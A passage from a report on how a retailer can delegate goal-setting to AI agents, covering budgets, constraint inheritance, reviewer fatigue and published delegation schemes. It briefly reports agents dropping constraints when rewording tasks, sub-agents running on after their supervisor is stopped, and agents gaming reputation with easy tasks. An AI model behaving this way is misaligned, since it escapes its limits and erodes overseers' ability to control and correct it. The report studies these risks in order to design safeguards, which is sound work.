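| Monitoring | Delivery manager | Warehouse manager | Compliance officer |
| Budget | $2,000 a month in extra delivery costs | $5,000 per promotion, $20,000 a month in total | $3,000 a month for refunds beyond the policy |
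| Expiry | After four weeks | After two weeks | After 90 days |
| Constraints copied into every sub-task | Drivers' hours, speed limits, no parcels left in the rain | No price below cost, daily cap on extra orders | 14-day minimum, refunds for faulty goods |
| Measure the agent does not control | Times from drivers' scanners, customer complaints | Company profit after returns, compared with weeks without promotions | Staff check of 50 random cases a month |
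| Condition for withdrawal | Complaints 10% above normal for two weeks, or any driver over the hours limit | Warehouse more than a day behind | One refusal of a refund the law requires |

The finance manager approves promotions instead of the marketing manager, because the marketing manager's bonus depends on sales. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this kind of separation, since a reviewer who gains from an approval has a reason not to object.

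The promotion budget needs an overall limit as well as a limit for each promotion. Otherwise all 12 agents could stay within their own limits and together spend $60,000. In the simplest case, given by Wei and Xiong (2026) in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, two agents that may each make one purchase will make two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same logic to temporary agents, whose combined budgets must fit within the remaining budget of the agent that created them.

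Copying the constraints matters because an agent can drop them when it rewords a task. Software can enforce some of them. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent that passes on work can narrow the permitted purpose, data, operations and destinations, but never widen them. In one example, a coordinator summarizing a confidential contract lets a formatting agent send text only to the user. If the coordinator tries to add an outside web address, the system rejects the request before the formatting agent receives any work. Software can check a list of addresses this way, but not a rule against leaving parcels in the rain, so the retailer also has to copy that rule in words and look at complaints.

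Withdrawal has to reach the temporary agents too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which someone stops a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unnoticed. An early expiry date limits the damage if the order to stop doesn't reach them.

### How long the reviews take

If each of the 12 agents proposes five goals a day and a person needs six minutes to review each goal, the reviews take six hours (12 × 5 × 6 = 360 minutes), most of one employee's working day. The retailer can reduce the load by having each agent submit its goals as one plan, or by giving agents narrow grants to set some goals without approval. In the table, three of each agent's five daily goals are route targets that it may set itself.

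| What the reviewer reads | Items a day | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal separately | 60 | 6 | 6 hours |
| One plan of five goals per agent | 12 | 15 | 3 hours |
| Only the goals that are not route targets | 24 | 6 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Those goals, in one plan per agent | 12 | 8 | 1 hour 36 minutes |

Reading plans together also helps show when several promotions need the warehouse in the same week, but it makes a bad goal easier to miss among four good ones.

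Some evidence suggests that people read plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of plans, according to the blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

If the reviewer has only one hour for all 60 goals, she can spend a minute on each. Suppose 12 of the goals are bad, and she would notice nine of those with six minutes per goal but only one with a minute per goal. The agents then hold the real authority, even though she has signed everything. For promotions, the retailer ends up close to the loss of 41 it wanted to avoid, and it also pays for her hour.

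Reviewers seem to become less careful with repetition. In Anthropic's comparison, as Hyrax relays it, human testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% throughout. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The test also used commands known to be dangerous, so it doesn't show that a classifier could recognize a poor promotion.

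*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary work, in 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Some of this could reflect justified trust in agents whose code had proved sound. But the median size of the code changes stayed the same, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

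More review can therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has approved 300 harmless ones and then approves a malicious one out of habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people. That works only if something other than the agent's own judgment identifies those actions. The retailer identifies them by the type of goal and the size of the budget.

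The information shown to the reviewer also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling computer files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make its effects clear. A promotion proposal should therefore state how many extra orders the agent expects and when they would reach the warehouse, not just the discount. The retailer could also plant a few proposals it knows are bad and count how many the reviewer catches.

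### Published schemes for delegating authority

Several published schemes cover parts of this arrangement, but most of them are designs that nobody has yet tested.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever delegates a task should keep dividing it until someone can check each result precisely. Oversight then depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Agents with little record of success face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a good record work more freely. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions and those it has passed on.

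This suits route targets, because the retailer can compare each target with actual delivery times. It suits promotions less well, because an accountant can check that a promotion stayed within budget, but not that a different promotion would have earned less. Dividing the promotion into smaller tasks doesn't supply that comparison. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so the retailer should keep separate records for routes and promotions. Their framework is a proposal, with no experiment to show how well it would work.

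Other schemes put an agent's authority in a mandate, a record of what it may do for someone else. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a digitally signed mandate that lists the agent's tools, the values it may enter, its quotas and the dates between which it may act. Each kind of action is automatic, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. A program between the agent and its tools checks every request by fixed rules, without using a language model, and refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover. An agent can issue a narrower mandate to another agent, but it can't turn an action that needs confirmation into an automatic one.

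The retailer could use such a mandate to require confirmation for discounts of up to 30% and forbid larger ones. A foolish 20% discount would still reach the finance manager, and if she confirmed it, the program would let it through. Racioppi acknowledges that "constraints bound authority, not judgment". His system is still under construction, and his planned tests include measuring how long people take to confirm a request and how often they abandon one.

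Ferreira includes the goal and the acceptable risk in the mandate. He also counts unnecessary changes as a loss, even when the agent completes its task. If an agent told to reduce late deliveries also rewrote the drivers' contracts, it would score badly. He reports no empirical results for this theory. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems for controlling agents' access and found none that covered all five parts of their own model. They haven't measured that model in use either.

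Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what is left for the user to do:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
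- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing else.

The same agent handles promotions and route targets, but the finance manager is an approver for promotions, while the delivery manager is closer to an observer for route targets. Giving each agent a single level would hide this difference. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same user request, so even the most autonomous agent in their example receives its goal from someone else. Their levels mainly describe execution autonomy.

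They propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, a tester would first let it work alone, then involve a user more and more until it succeeded often enough. They have not run this test. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the levels. This shows that others find the levels useful, but not that the levels prevent harm.

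Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, did test his scheme, although only on financial decisions. It blends the AI's recommendation with that of an established method:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

If the agent recommends a delivery target of 38 minutes and the retailer's old planning method gives 44, giving the agent's recommendation a weight (α) of 0.25 sets the target at 42.5 minutes. The system estimates current conditions using Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. It tends to lower α when those estimates are uncertain, change abruptly or point to costly outcomes, and it does not raise α just because the agent becomes more confident in its answers.

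Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets, with 100 runs in each of four conditions. It scored highest in three, but when the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back to the established method did better. The score favored the kind of caution Dixon had built into his policy, so the investment returns are a useful second check. In 500 separate runs per condition, an AI that became unreliable lost 2.5% a year when it had full control, while the adaptive policy gained 5.6%. A reliable AI with full control gained 8.9%, compared with 6.1% under the adaptive policy. Dixon also replayed historical market data using stored AI outputs, but he hasn't tested the policy on a live system or on several interacting agents.

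The retailer can blend numerical goals, such as delivery targets, but it can't average "fewer breakages" and "faster deliveries". For goals like these, it could treat α as the share of regions where the agents choose the goal. With α at 0.25, the agents would choose in three of the twelve regions and head office in the other nine.

### When the decision changes

The retailer's decisions depend on guesses about b and s. With v still at 36, the agent should decide wherever the table shows a loss below 36.

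| Agent's bias (b) | Loss on route targets (s = 2) | Loss on promotion targets (s = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 29 |
| 3 | 11 | 34 |
| 4 | 18 | 41 |
| 5 | 27 | 50 |
| 6 | 38 | 61 |

The decision on routes changes if the bias rises above about 5.8 minutes, and the decision on promotions changes if it falls below about 3.3 points. With a bias of 4, the decision changes at a spillover of 20. If a stricter cap on extra orders reduced the promotions' spillover from 25 to 15, the loss would be 31 and the agent could set promotions itself.

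To estimate b, the retailer can test the agent as the parcel company did, using 16 routes whose best targets its planners already know. Suppose the agent's targets are four minutes too fast on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The true average is then probably between three and five minutes. The variation adds 2² = 4 to the loss, so even if the true average is five minutes, the total loss is 25 + 4 + 2 = 31, and the agent should keep the decision. For promotions, the retailer could find the best discount by offering different discounts to similar groups of customers.

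Head office staff can take the same test, using only the reports they normally receive. Their average squared error is an estimate of v. If rushing makes them typically miss the best discount by seven points instead of six, v is 49, and the agent should set promotions despite the spillover.

Spillovers are harder to estimate because they appear in other units' accounts. The retailer could pick 20 weeks at random for a promotion and compare them with 20 weeks without one, counting warehouse overtime, late orders and extra customer service work. If one unit of loss in the model is worth $10, a spillover of 25 means $250 per promotion. But if these costs normally vary by about $300 from week to week, a measured difference of $250 could reflect a true cost anywhere from about $60 to $440. That is a spillover of 6 to 44, which includes the dividing line of 20, so after 40 weeks the retailer still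 wouldn't know who should decide.

A trial with one agent can also be misleading. If the warehouse can handle 1,000 extra orders a day and each promotion brings in 150, one promotion causes no delay, and neither do six, but 12 bring in 1,800 orders and overwhelm it. The trial should therefore include weeks in which all 12 agents run promotions, with staff ready to stop them.

The retailer also needs to repeat the trials when it changes the model, because a new version may have a different bias. Feng and colleagues likewise propose requiring their certificates to be renewed whenever an agent's model, tools or surroundings change.
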